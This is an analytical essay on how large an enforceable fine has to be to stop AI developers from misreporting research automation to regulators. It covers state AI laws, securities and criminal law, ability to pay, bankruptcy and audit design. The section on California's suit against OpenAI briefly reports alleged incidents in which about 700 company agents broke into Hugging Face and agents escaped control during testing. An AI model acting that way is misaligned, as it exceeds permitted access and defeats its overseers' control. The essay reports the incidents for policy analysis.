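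A court would have good reason to reject the daily count, because legislators evidently knew how to write a daily penalty and left it out for false statements about risk. *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 22757.4*, part of a separate California law on AI transparency, makes each day a separate violation with a $5,000 penalty, but SB 53 has no such rule. New York and Illinois charge $1,000 a day, but only for the disclosure statements in which developers list their owners, addresses and contacts.

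Public.Law's *Financial Code section 5310* shows a different formula in California law. It caps penalties at $1 million, or at $1 million a day up to $5 million for a continuing violation, and treats people who profit from the violation separately. A cap that rises with the gain from a violation would help much more than one that rises with its duration.

### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and California's largest claims may rest on those. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over a July attack in which about 700 of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still,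 in principle, count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and court orders to stop the practices. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified.

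One allegation is close to misreporting. The state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court treated each of the 54 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would start at about $270,000, which is less than a single maximum fine under SB 53.

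The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high, at $1,250 per violation, because the company had sent out so many misleading communications. Penalties for a false safety promise to millions of ChatGPT users might add up in the same way. A confidential report goes only to the regulator, so the state could count few violations. Per-violation penalties are therefore weakest for the confidential reports that ARI proposes and that SB 53 already requires on the internal use of AI models.

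Taking away the profits doesn't solve the problem either. If the large developer has to return its $20 billion whenever it is caught, but is caught only a quarter of the time, lying still earns it $15 billion on average. Bringing that average down to zero would take a further fine of $60 billion each time it is caught. The court orders could matter more than the money in this case, since a judge could make OpenAI change how it tests its models, and no statute caps what that would cost.

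### Securities law and federal false-statement law

A developer with listed shares also has to be truthful with investors. Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, prohibits materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares. Investors who lost money can sue, and they can claim more the further the share price falls. Tyco International agreed in 2007 to pay its investors nearly $3 billion after an accounting scandal. A 25% chance of paying that much would deter misreporting worth up to about $740 million to the developer, roughly twice what the European cap can deter.

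Investors would first have to show that the false statement reached the market. They never see a confidential filing, so a false one is unlikely to support a claim unless the developer repeats the figure in public or hides the legal risk it has taken on. Reporting high automation may also raise the share price, so a developer might be tempted to give investors a high figure and the regulator a low one. That would be risky because each statement would be evidence against the other.

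Critics of these suits, including the legal scholar John Coffee, object that shareholders end up paying shareholders. The company pays with money that belongs to its current owners, and many of the investors it compensates still own shares. Someone with a broad portfolio may both pay and receive compensation, and gain nothing after the lawyers' fees. The objection is strong against the suits as compensation but weaker against them as a deterrent, because the company still loses the money. Even so, shareholders who roughly break even have little reason to press managers to be honest.

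Federal criminal law fits misreporting better. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It would apply to a federal reporting scheme, but not ordinarily to a summary that a developer sends to California. The usual maximum for a company is $500,000 per offence, but a separate provision allows a fine of twice the gain or twice the loss. (Section 1001 can also send individuals to prison.)

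A fine of twice the large developer's gain would be $40 billion, far more than any AI statute allows. That is still only half of what the regulator needs when the chance of detection is 25%, so the chance would have to rise to 50% for this fine to be enough. The Supreme Court's decision in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) implies that prosecutors would also have to prove the size of the gain to a jury beyond reasonable doubt, which would be difficult because the figure is so uncertain.

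In practice, companies have paid much less. Volkswagen, which deceived American regulators about diesel emissions for years, pleaded guilty in 2017 to charges that included importing cars using false statements. Its criminal fine was $2.8 billion. A 25% chance of a fine that size would deter a gain of $700 million.

### The constitutional limit

If Congress or a state authorised an $80 billion fine, a developer would challenge it under the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive fines. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) that a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offence. In that case, a traveller failed to report $357,144 in cash when he tried to leave the country, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Court refused because the money was lawfully his and the government had lost little except the information that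 the cash was leaving the country. The justices also noted that the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000.

A developer could use much of this reasoning, arguing that it too had withheld only information and that three states had set the penalty for a similar lie at $3 million or less. The government would reply that information about a possible catastrophe matters far more than information about a suitcase of cash. That reply is good if the government can show how the lie increased the danger. It would find it harder to defend the part of the fine that makes up for lies it never catches, because the constitutional test concerns the gravity of the offence, which does not depend on how often auditors find such lies.

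The Supreme Court has not decided whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies. Colorado's highest court ruled in 2019 that it does, and that when fines build up daily, judges should test each day's fine rather than the total. Where courts follow that approach, a large penalty would be more likely to survive a challenge if the legislature set many moderate fines instead of one very large one.

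### Why legislators chose low caps

Amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York's law originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the reduction as bringing the penalties closer to California's. The New York Law Journal (2025) reported that the governor had pressed for lower amounts and called the resulting stakes "modest".

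Consistency between states is one reason for this, and political support is probably another. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill, and only five legislators voted against it. Higher fines might have reduced that support. California's legislators also presented SB 53 mainly as a transparency law and wrote that regulation should balance the benefits of AI against its risks.

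Low fines limit the damage from mistakes. If the state wrongly fines an honest developer over one report in 20, a $1 million fine costs the developer an average of $50,000 per report, compared with $5 billion under the $100 billion fine discussed earlier. Low fines may also make developers less afraid to speak. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That is a fair worry about interviews and blog posts, but it applies less to compulsory reports, because a developer has to file them, though it can still be vague.

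At the signing of the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul accepted that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. But restoring the original figures of $10 million and $30 million would hardly help. If the chance of detection is 25%, a $10 million fine deters gains of only up to $2.5 million, and a $30 million fine deters gains of up to $7.5 million. A cap that rises with the developer's turnover, as Europe's does, is a better starting point, though Europe's 3% is still much too low.

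## How much can be collected from a developer

If legislators removed the caps on fines, the next limit would be how much the developer could pay. The examples so far have assumed that a regulator could collect $100 billion from the large developer, a tenth of its market value, and $1 billion from the small one, a fifth of its market value. To estimate this amount for a real company, a regulator has to go through the accounts and work out what each item would fetch if the company had to pay quickly.

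### From the accounts to payable assets

Cash and short-term investments are the first assets to count because nobody has to find a buyer for them. An unused bank credit line may also help, but banks usually keep the right to refuse to lend when a borrower's prospects get much worse, so it is safer to count only a small part of the line.

Developers often use chips and buildings as security for loans, and the lender is then repaid first from any sale. Suppose the large developer's own chips cost $40 billion, would sell second-hand for $25 billion, and secure a loan of $20 billion. A sale would leave $5 billion for a fine. If the second-hand price fell to $15 billion, the sale would leave nothing for the fine, and the lender would compete with the regulator for the developer's other assets to recover the $5 billion it was still owed.

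Penalties cannot be collected from rented computing, because it belongs to someone else, and leading developers rent most of theirs. OpenAI spent only $46 million on capital equipment in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*. It had no debt, but it had promised to buy about $665 billion of goods and services, mostly computing. These promises do not count as debt in the accounts, but suppliers would claim compensation if OpenAI broke them.

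The rest is software, trained models, the brand and what the staff know. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that assets like these are often hard to sell, or worth little, once a company defaults. Staff can leave for a rival immediately because California does not enforce non-compete agreements. In November 2023, within days of OpenAI's board removing Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 employees threatened to quit. A competitor might still pay for a good model, but less each month as newer ones appear.

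| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | $110 billion | $900 million |
| Credit it could still draw | $5 billion | $0 |
| Chips and buildings, after repaying lenders | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Rented computing | $0 | $0 |
| Models, software and brand, sold in a hurry | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Wages, taxes and other bills due soon | −$30 billion | −$150 million |
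| Payable assets | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The final deduction assumes that the developer stays in business. If it closed, suppliers could also claim payment for years of computing it had agreed to buy but would never use, and there might be nothing left for the regulator.

### Why market value is a poor guide

A regulator cannot seize the future profits behind the large developer's $1 trillion market value, but the developer could sell new shares to investors who expect those profits. To raise $200 billion for a fine, it would have to give the new investors a fifth of the company. If news of the lie had already cut its value to $400 billion, they would want half.

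Recent fundraising by two developers, neither of which had just admitted lying to a regulator, shows how much this depends on investors' mood. Anthropic raised about $119.5 billion before expenses from its stock market listing and a simultaneous private share sale (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to raise $20 billion. It had reportedly secured $11 billion by early November (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026), and a month later it was giving investors more time.

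Exposing a lie lowers the share price because the gain from misreporting disappears, which takes $20 billion off the large developer's value. Investors also subtract what they expect fines and lawsuits to cost, and they may stop trusting the company's other figures. When Volkswagen's emissions cheating came out in September 2015, its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days.

Lost trust can cost a company more than the legal penalties, depending on whom it deceived. In a 2008 paper, Jonathan Karpoff and two other economists studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. They estimated that damage to reputation cost these companies 7.5 times as much as all the legal penalties. An earlier study by Karpoff and others found almost no such damage when companies broke environmental laws, probably because the violations did not harm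 their customers and investors. A developer that understates its research automation to a regulator may likewise suffer little damage to its reputation, unless investors or customers had relied on the same figure.

Share prices also move without any scandal. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Financial Times put it at $1.4 trillion in early December. A fine set as a share of market value would have shrunk by a fifth in two weeks, although Anthropic's cash had hardly changed.

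### Trout's $20 billion test

Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asked which developers could pay an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as a forecast of the harm. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each has net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt.

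He placed Anthropic among the startups, using a valuation of about $60 billion and annualised revenue of about $2 billion, although he thought it was the most likely of them to raise more money. The outcome for OpenAI, valued at $300 billion, was uncertain because its investors might have put in more money or rushed to sell. He considered xAI safer because it had Elon Musk's backing and perhaps $4 billion of its own chips. But Musk would have had no legal duty to pay xAI's debts, so this view was partly a guess that he would pay them voluntarily.

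These figures are now far out of date. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, based on the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total on hand at $131 billion. Anthropic has raised more money since then, but some of it may have gone to existing shareholders, because the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) allowed them to sell shares too. Its reserves are therefore probably between $200 billion and $240 billion.

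The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. The only figure for its cash, more than $100 billion at the end of September, comes from *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), an AI-generated finance column that credits the Chinese news service Cailian Press. The figures for its losses come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026), which cites people familiar with its finances.

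| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation used by Trout | About $60 billion | $300 billion |
| Valuation in late 2026 | $1.5 trillion at its listing | $1.25 trillion, sought from investors |
| Cash | About $200–240 billion | More than $100 billion |
| $20 billion as a share of cash | 8–10% | Up to 20% |
| Cash flow | $3.45 billion gained in the first half of 2026 | $45 billion loss expected in 2026 |
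| Computing and other purchase commitments | $630 billion, 70% of it non-cancellable | About $665 billion in March |

Anthropic and OpenAI would both now pass this test. An $80 billion fine, the amount that would deter the large developer from misreporting, would be harder to meet. Anthropic could pay it from cash. OpenAI might have $20 billion left after paying, enough for about five months at this year's rate of spending. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, so it would need new investors quickly.

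A developer that is losing money may also have less left to collect by the time a case ends, because an audit, a trial and the appeals could take years. OpenAI expects to use up another $40 billion in 2027. If it raises no more money, half of today's cash might be gone by the end of that year. A court order freezing some of the cash early could therefore help a regulator collect more than a larger fine would later.

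### What bankruptcy does to a fine

American bankruptcy law ranks most government fines below ordinary debts when a company is liquidated. Under Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code, a trustee sells what the company owns and pays its creditors in a fixed order. Secured lenders take the assets pledged to them. The trustee then pays the costs of the case and some wages and taxes, followed by suppliers and people the company has injured. A fine that does not compensate the government for an actual loss is paid only after all of these, because otherwise suppliers and victims would bear part of a punishment meant for the company.

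Suppose the small developer closes with $1 billion to distribute and owes a $4 billion fine and $600 million to suppliers. Because the fine ranks below the suppliers' claims, the suppliers receive their full $600 million and the regulator gets the remaining $400 million. If the fine ranked equally with those claims, the regulator would get about $870 million and the suppliers about $130 million.

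Shareholders receive nothing in either case, so the ranking hardly changes their reasons to be honest. But equal ranking would cost the suppliers, as creditors, $470 million, which would give them a reason to check whether the developer was telling its regulator the truth.

The same ranking could leave the regulator of a much richer company with nothing. Anthropic cannot cancel about $441 billion of its computing contracts. If it closed and its suppliers could resell only half that capacity, they could claim about $220 billion, roughly as much as all the cash it now has. A developer that could easily pay a fine while in business might therefore pay none of it after a collapse.

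A bankruptcy filing also stops most attempts to collect money from the company. Regulators can still continue a case, ask the court to set the fine, and enforce orders that protect the public, such as an order to correct a report. But they can collect the fine only through the bankruptcy.

Many large companies reorganise under Chapter 11, which lets them keep operating while a court approves a plan to pay part of their debts and cancel the rest. A creditor that objects to the plan must get at least as much as it would in a liquidation, which for a regulator may be nothing. In *United States v. Reorganized CF&I Fabricators of Utah* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that judges in a reorganisation cannot rank a tax penalty below ordinary debts merely because it is a penalty. A regulator may therefore collect more in a reorganisation than in a liquidation, but the company can usually have any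 unpaid part of a civil fine cancelled.

Since 2005, reorganising in bankruptcy has not cancelled a company's debts to American government bodies for money, property, services or credit that it obtained by deception. This rule could cover a developer that lied to win a government contract, but probably not one that lied to avoid a limit on its research, because the government would have given it nothing. Federal criminal fines also survive bankruptcy, under a separate statute, so a criminal fine for making false statements would be harder to escape than a civil fine for the same report.

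Even then, a bankruptcy court can let a company sell its models, equipment and customer contracts to a buyer that does not take on its old debts, and the staff can move to the buyer. The regulator keeps its claim against the old company, which has little left except the proceeds of the sale.

### Would a regulator ruin a developer?

The owners can lose much more than the regulator collects. If bankruptcy wiped out the small developer's shareholders, they would lose shares worth $5 billion. A 25% chance of that is an expected loss of $1.25 billion, which is more than the $1 billion they would gain by lying. The large developer's shareholders would face an expected loss of $250 billion, compared with a gain of $20 billion. On these figures, both companies should tell the truth.

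Trout makes a related criticism of the judgment-proof model, which assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now. The model leaves out future profits, anything else the company would lose in bankruptcy, and goals other than money. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

This objection holds only if developers believe that the authorities would force them into liquidation. A regulator would collect $400 million by liquidating the small developer. It could instead settle for $1 billion and let the company continue, which would also save jobs and avoid a long court fight. The shareholders would then keep most of their stake, and the expected cost of lying would fall back to $250 million. A developer that foresees the settlement has little reason to fear liquidation, so $1 billion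 remains the safer figure for designing a scheme.

The more important the developer, the more tempted the government is to settle. Trout argues that a government cannot convincingly promise to let an industry fail when the economy or national security depends on it, and that American administrations of both parties increasingly see AI in this way. The government could help a developer without a bailout by offering cheap loans or new contracts, or by accepting a smaller fine.

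Anthropic's recent experience shows that the American government will hurt a leading developer in some circumstances. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. The Department of War also declared the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeal panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic could still serve its other customers, whereas a fine that shut it down would have cut off businesses across the economy. The threat of such a fine is more believable when other developers could take over the work than when a country has only one leading developer.

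### When a company has little left to lose

A company close to insolvency has a reason to take bets it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the small developer has assets of $1 billion and debts of $900 million. If it carries on safely, its shareholders have $100 million. It could instead put everything into a risky training run with a 30% chance of raising its assets to $2 billion and a 70% chance of leaving only $200 million.

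The run would be a bad investment, because it would leave the company with $740 million on average, less than it has now. But the shareholders would receive $1.1 billion if it worked and nothing if it failed, an average of $330 million. The run would more than triple their expected wealth and cut the creditors' expected repayment from $900 million to $410 million.

A false report can be the same kind of bet. If a limit on automated research would put the company out of business anyway, a fine can't make its owners any worse off, and they gain if nobody notices the lie. A regulator could create this situation itself, because a developer expecting a ruinous penalty may need a risky project to succeed in order to pay it.

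Evidence from other industries is mixed. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) studied 31 companies that had fallen into distress after heavy borrowing and found no sign that they took bigger risks. Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies drilled fewer risky exploratory wells as their debts grew relative to their assets. Assaf Eisdorfer (2008), by contrast, found that distressed manufacturers invested more when uncertainty rose, as the theory predicts. Lenders often restrict what a borrower may do, which can explain part of the difference.

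AI startups have raised money mainly from shareholders, who profit when a gamble succeeds, so they have fewer lenders to restrain them. Trout thinks many founders worry much more about falling behind competitors than about a rare disaster. A startup that fails to grow can lose its investors and be forced to close or sell. Misreporting may allow such a company to survive, and the $1 billion in the small developer's example looks modest compared with that gain.

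### Keeping assets out of reach

A company can also arrange its affairs so that a court can take little from it. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that this was becoming so cheap and easy that the whole system of civil liability might fail. A company can pledge everything to lenders, who then rank ahead of victims and regulators. It can also put valuable property into one company and dangerous work into another, sell its equipment and rent it back, or move assets abroad.

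LoPucki's critics doubted that large companies would make themselves judgment-proof. James White examined the accounts of public companies and found little sign that they were borrowing more against their assets to avoid liability. Steven Schwarcz argued that judgment-proofing usually costs more than it saves when a company deals with outsiders, because lenders and buyers want payment for the risks they take on. Thirty years later, large companies still pay very large judgments, so LoPucki's prediction has not come true for them.

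Leading AI developers don't appear to be hiding their wealth either. They rent computing because it lets them grow faster than building data centres would, and they hold very large amounts of cash, which is the easiest asset to seize. That could change, because Anthropic has begun buying some of its own chips and both companies plan to borrow. If they pledge the chips to lenders, their accounts will show more equipment, but little of it will be available to pay a fine.

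Small companies are a greater concern. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins (1990) tested whether liability had pushed hazardous work towards companies with little to lose. They compared American industries by workers' exposure to carcinogens. The resulting cancers take decades to appear, so a small company can pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. Between 1967 and 1980, the number of small companies grew faster in more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by about 20%.

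The result fits the theory, but the study compared whole industries rather than following particular jobs from large companies to small ones. Hazardous industries may have attracted small companies for other reasons, such as lighter regulation. The estimate also concerns harm that appears decades later, whereas an audit could expose a false report within months.

Still, an AI developer could use the same method. Suppose the large developer pays the small one to run its most automated research, and the small one files the false report. The most a regulator could collect falls from $100 billion to $1 billion, and at a 25% chance of detection, the maximum expected penalty falls from $25 billion to $250 million. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies together, so a developer cannot avoid the law's fines merely by using a small subsidiary. That rule would not cover an independent contractor,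 so a regulator would also need to require whoever commissions the research to report on it.

### Takata and Volkswagen

Takata and Volkswagen both falsified test data, but they differed greatly in how much they could pay. Takata, a Japanese airbag maker, sent carmakers false test results for inflators that could explode and spray metal at drivers. Volkswagen installed software that cut its diesel cars' emissions when it detected a test, and lied to American regulators about the results. Both companies pleaded guilty in early 2017.

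| | Takata | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $25 million | $2.8 billion |
| Other main American payments | $850 million to carmakers and $125 million to injured people | $1.5 billion in civil penalties and up to $14.7 billion under a 2016 settlement |
| Who paid | Takata, using the sale of its business for the carmakers' share | Volkswagen, from its reserves and profits |
| What happened to the company | Bankrupt within four months of its plea | Survived, at a total cost of more than €30 billion |

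Recalls, rather than its $1 billion plea agreement, ruined Takata. They covered about 100 million airbag inflators worldwide, and the research firm Tokyo Shoko Research estimated the company's total liabilities at about $15 billion. A rival, Key Safety Systems, bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion but did not take on the recall debts. The carmakers received their $850 million in restitution from that sale but had to pay most of their recall costs themselves.

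The judge in Takata's case said he could have fined the company as much as $1.5 billion, but that such a fine would probably have destroyed it and delayed the replacement of dangerous airbags. He fined it $25 million instead, and Takata collapsed anyway. Threatening to ruin a developer presents the same difficulty, because a court has a strong reason to be lenient when the public needs a company to repair the damage it has done or to keep supplying something essential.

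Volkswagen could pay because it was large and profitable. It sold more than €200 billion of cars and services a year, and its operating profit in 2016, before special charges, was €14.6 billion. The scandal cost it about two years of such profits, spread over a longer period. A regulator that is willing to wait can collect from a profitable company's future earnings. But if a developer expects to lose $40 billion next year, waiting could reduce the amount the regulator can collect.

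Most of what Volkswagen paid over its emissions scandal went towards buying back cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. The American criminal fine was less than a tenth of the total. A developer that lied about research automation might never have to pay anything beyond a fine, because no customer would have bought a defective product and victims of a later disaster would struggle to prove that the lie had caused it.

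What happened to the managers had little to do with how much their companies could pay. American prosecutors charged three former Takata executives, who stayed in Japan and never stood trial in the United States. Takata's chairman, Shigehisa Takada, faced no American charges, but he resigned and his family lost its controlling stake. An American court sentenced the Volkswagen manager Oliver Schmidt to seven years in prison and the engineer James Liang to 40 months. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and gave two of them prison sentences. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, resigned within days of the scandal and later agreed to pay the company €11.2 million. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in 2024 and stopped within weeks because of his health.

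## Auditing and sanctioning when the fine cannot rise

Once a fine has reached its ceiling, a regulator can still audit more often, target its audits better, treat honest developers less harshly, or threaten those who lie with non-monetary penalties.

### The audit rate a capped fine needs

Call the largest fine the regulator can collect *F*, the share of reports it audits *a*, and the chance that an audit exposes a lie *e*. With *g* again standing for the gain from misreporting, the break-even rule becomes:

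*a* ≥ *g* ÷ (*F* × *e*)

The large developer gains $20 billion by lying and can pay $100 billion. If an audit has a 50% chance of exposing a lie, the regulator has to audit 40% of the developer's reports to deter it from lying. For the small developer, which gains $1 billion and can pay $1 billion, the required rate is 200%, so fines alone cannot deter it even if every report is audited. Under the European cap of 3% of turnover, fines alone cannot deter the large developer either, because the required rate is about 2,700%.

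With more thorough audits, the regulator can audit fewer reports. If an audit exposed 80% of lies, the regulator would need to check only 25% of the large developer's reports. Thorough audits may also be better because companies respond to inspections. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, says a factory can set up clean dummy areas so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to find the dirty one. In his own model, frequent inspections lead companies to spend more on concealment, while thorough inspections lead them to choose equipment that is easier to inspect. An AI developer could dilute its records in the same way by adding hundreds of small projects that people really do run by hand.

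### Auditing the reports that pay

A regulator can save audits by ignoring reports that nobody would want to fake. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, modelled a company that knows its own costs better than the regulator who sets its prices. The company gains by exaggerating its costs. In the best policy, the regulator audits when the company reports high costs, and orders a refund to customers if the actual costs turn out lower than the report implied. Put simply, the company has no reason to exaggerate if:

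audit rate for high-cost reports × refund ≥ extra revenue from exaggerating

For research automation, the low figures are the suspicious ones. Suppose a limit applies to developers that automate more than half of their research, and ten developers like the large one file reports. Four report automating more than half and accept the limit. The regulator can skip those four and audit 40% of the other six, which takes 2.4 audits on average instead of the four needed to audit 40% of all ten.

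If audits deter developers from misreporting risk, they will find nothing, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to skip them. Developers that expect this will lie. *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment* (2015) examines an auditor that cannot commit to a plan in advance, and concludes that the highest possible penalty is then not always best, because a moderate one can give the auditor more reason to investigate. A simpler remedy is for legislators to require a minimum number of audits.

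### Making honesty cost less

The gain from misreporting depends on how differently the regulator treats developers that report high automation and those that report low automation. If the regulator cannot raise the fine, it can reduce this gain by treating the two groups more alike.

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, worked out by how much. In their model, a funding agency or an employer gives one prize to one of several applicants, relying on what they claim about themselves. It later learns the truth about the winner but can destroy only a fraction *c* of the prize's value, perhaps because the winner has already enjoyed part of it or because a court may take the winner's side. An agency that always chose the highest claim would find everyone making the highest claim, and might as well draw lots. Applicants tell the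 truth only if:

chance of winning with the weakest claim ≥ (1 − *c*) × chance with the best claim

The small developer's expected fine of $250 million is a quarter of its gain, so *c* is 25%. Suppose the prize is permission to expand its automated research. The regulator could grant permission to every developer that reports low automation, but to keep reports honest it would also have to grant it three times out of four to those that report high automation. If the small developer had high automation, it would then expect to gain $750 million from reporting honestly, the same as from lying. If the regulator instead refused every developer that reported high automation, developers would stop reporting it.

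This result is uncomfortable because the regulator must let most of the developers that worry it continue. A milder limit on all of them, costing each no more than $250 million, would keep the small developer honest just as well and would probably be easier to defend than a lottery.

Li (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments*, added a cost for each inspection. In this model, the necessary inspection rate for a given claim is:

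(1 − chance with the weakest claim ÷ chance with this claim) ÷ *c*

Here *c* is the share of the prize that the winner can expect to lose if audited. For the small developer that is 50%, because an audit has an even chance of costing it $1 billion. Giving honest developers 75% of the best treatment requires auditing 50% of reports, the rate assumed in the earlier examples. Giving them only half requires auditing every report, so the regulator can't go lower than that. If *c* fell to 25%, the regulator would have to audit every report just to offer the 75%.

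Li also proved that when inspections cost too much relative to the available punishment, the best rule is to ignore the claims and choose at random. The equivalent for an AI regulator is to impose the same limit on every company, whatever it reports. That limit would be too strict for some companies and too lax for others, but none would gain by lying.

### Paying for verified honesty

In 1989 the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found that a tax authority should often reward taxpayers whose returns it has checked and found truthful. A reward deters lying because a taxpayer who cheats and is caught loses it. If auditors sometimes miss a lie, however, some liars collect the reward as well. With a reward *R* for passing an audit, the developer tells the truth if:

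*a* × *e* × (*F* + *R*) ≥ *g*

The reward therefore deters lying as a larger fine would, and it works even if the developer has no money. But it is expensive. At a 25% detection probability, the fine and the reward have to add up to $4 billion for the small developer, so the reward for passing an audit would have to be $3 billion. With half of all reports audited, the public would pay an average of $1.5 billion for each honest report, which is more than the developer could gain by lying. Auditing every report would cut the reward to $1 billion, but the public would then pay it for every honest report. People might also found AI companies just to collect the reward.

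Non-cash rewards, such as quicker decisions on government contracts, would cost the public less, but such a reward is unlikely to be worth $3 billion to a company valued at $5 billion.

### Auditing past offenders more often

Lighter inspection is another reward that costs the regulator little. Winston Harrington (1988), an economist, used it to explain why American companies mostly obeyed pollution rules although fines were rare and small. In his model, the regulator keeps two groups of companies and inspects one of them much more often. A company caught breaking the rules moves into the heavily inspected group, and it can return only after an inspection finds it compliant. While it is there, it complies if:

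cost of complying ≤ expected fine + value of the chance to return

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the idea on 114 students playing for money. Players in the lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, while those in the strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150, but a player in that group whom inspectors found compliant had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group. The chance to return was worth about 112, so players should always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. The students complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient group.

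The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect more than the predicted size, and the theory itself is not very reassuring for AI. It predicts that companies in the lenient group cheat until someone catches them, comply in the strict group until they return to the lenient one, and then cheat again. Higher average compliance can be enough for a regulator of river pollution, but not for one that needs to know this quarter whether anyone reviews the work of AI agents.

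The extra deterrence is also limited. With the experiment's numbers, complying stops being worthwhile once it costs more than about 350, or 2.3 times the expected fine, but the large developer's gain is 53 times what the European cap can deter. For the small developer, one fine already takes everything it can pay, so the prospect of more audits adds little. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, also showed that Harrington's result may fail when companies differ and the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs, as is surely the case with AI developers.

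Some versions of the scheme add a third group for repeat offenders, who can never leave it. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a violation, every company eventually ends up in this group. At the earlier rate of one wrongful fine per 20 reports, an honest developer filing every quarter could expect its first wrongful fine within about five years.

Auditing an offender's past reports looks more promising than auditing its future ones. In tax experiments by James Alm and colleagues (1993), people complied more when being caught led to audits of their earlier returns than when it led to audits of their later ones. Someone facing only future audits can cheat until caught and then report honestly for a while. Regulators usually can't measure last year's emissions, but they can read last year's computing logs if the law requires developers to keep them, as ARI proposes.

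### Lower fines for developers that correct themselves

A developer that has already lied may still tell the truth later if the terms are good enough. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, found that an offender will come forward if:

reduced fine ≤ detection probability × full fine

With a 25% detection probability and the fine at its maximum, the reduced fine could be up to $25 billion for the large developer and $250 million for the small one. If the regulator sets it at that limit, lying costs the same on average as before, so deterrence is unchanged. The regulator also saves the cost of auditing those who confess. The fine for those who stay silent has to remain at the maximum, or they lose their reason to confess.

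In Kaplow and Shavell's model, offenders keep what they gained from the act. An AI developer that corrects its report, however, may trigger the limit it was avoiding and lose any gain still to come. Suppose half of the small developer's gain is still to come. Confessing would certainly cost it that $500 million, while staying quiet would cost it at most $375 million on average, including the remaining gain it would lose if an audit exposed the lie. It would therefore stay quiet even if the reduced fine for confessing were zero. The large developer, with $10 billion still to come, would confess only if the regulator lowered its reduced fine from $25 billion to $17.5 billion.

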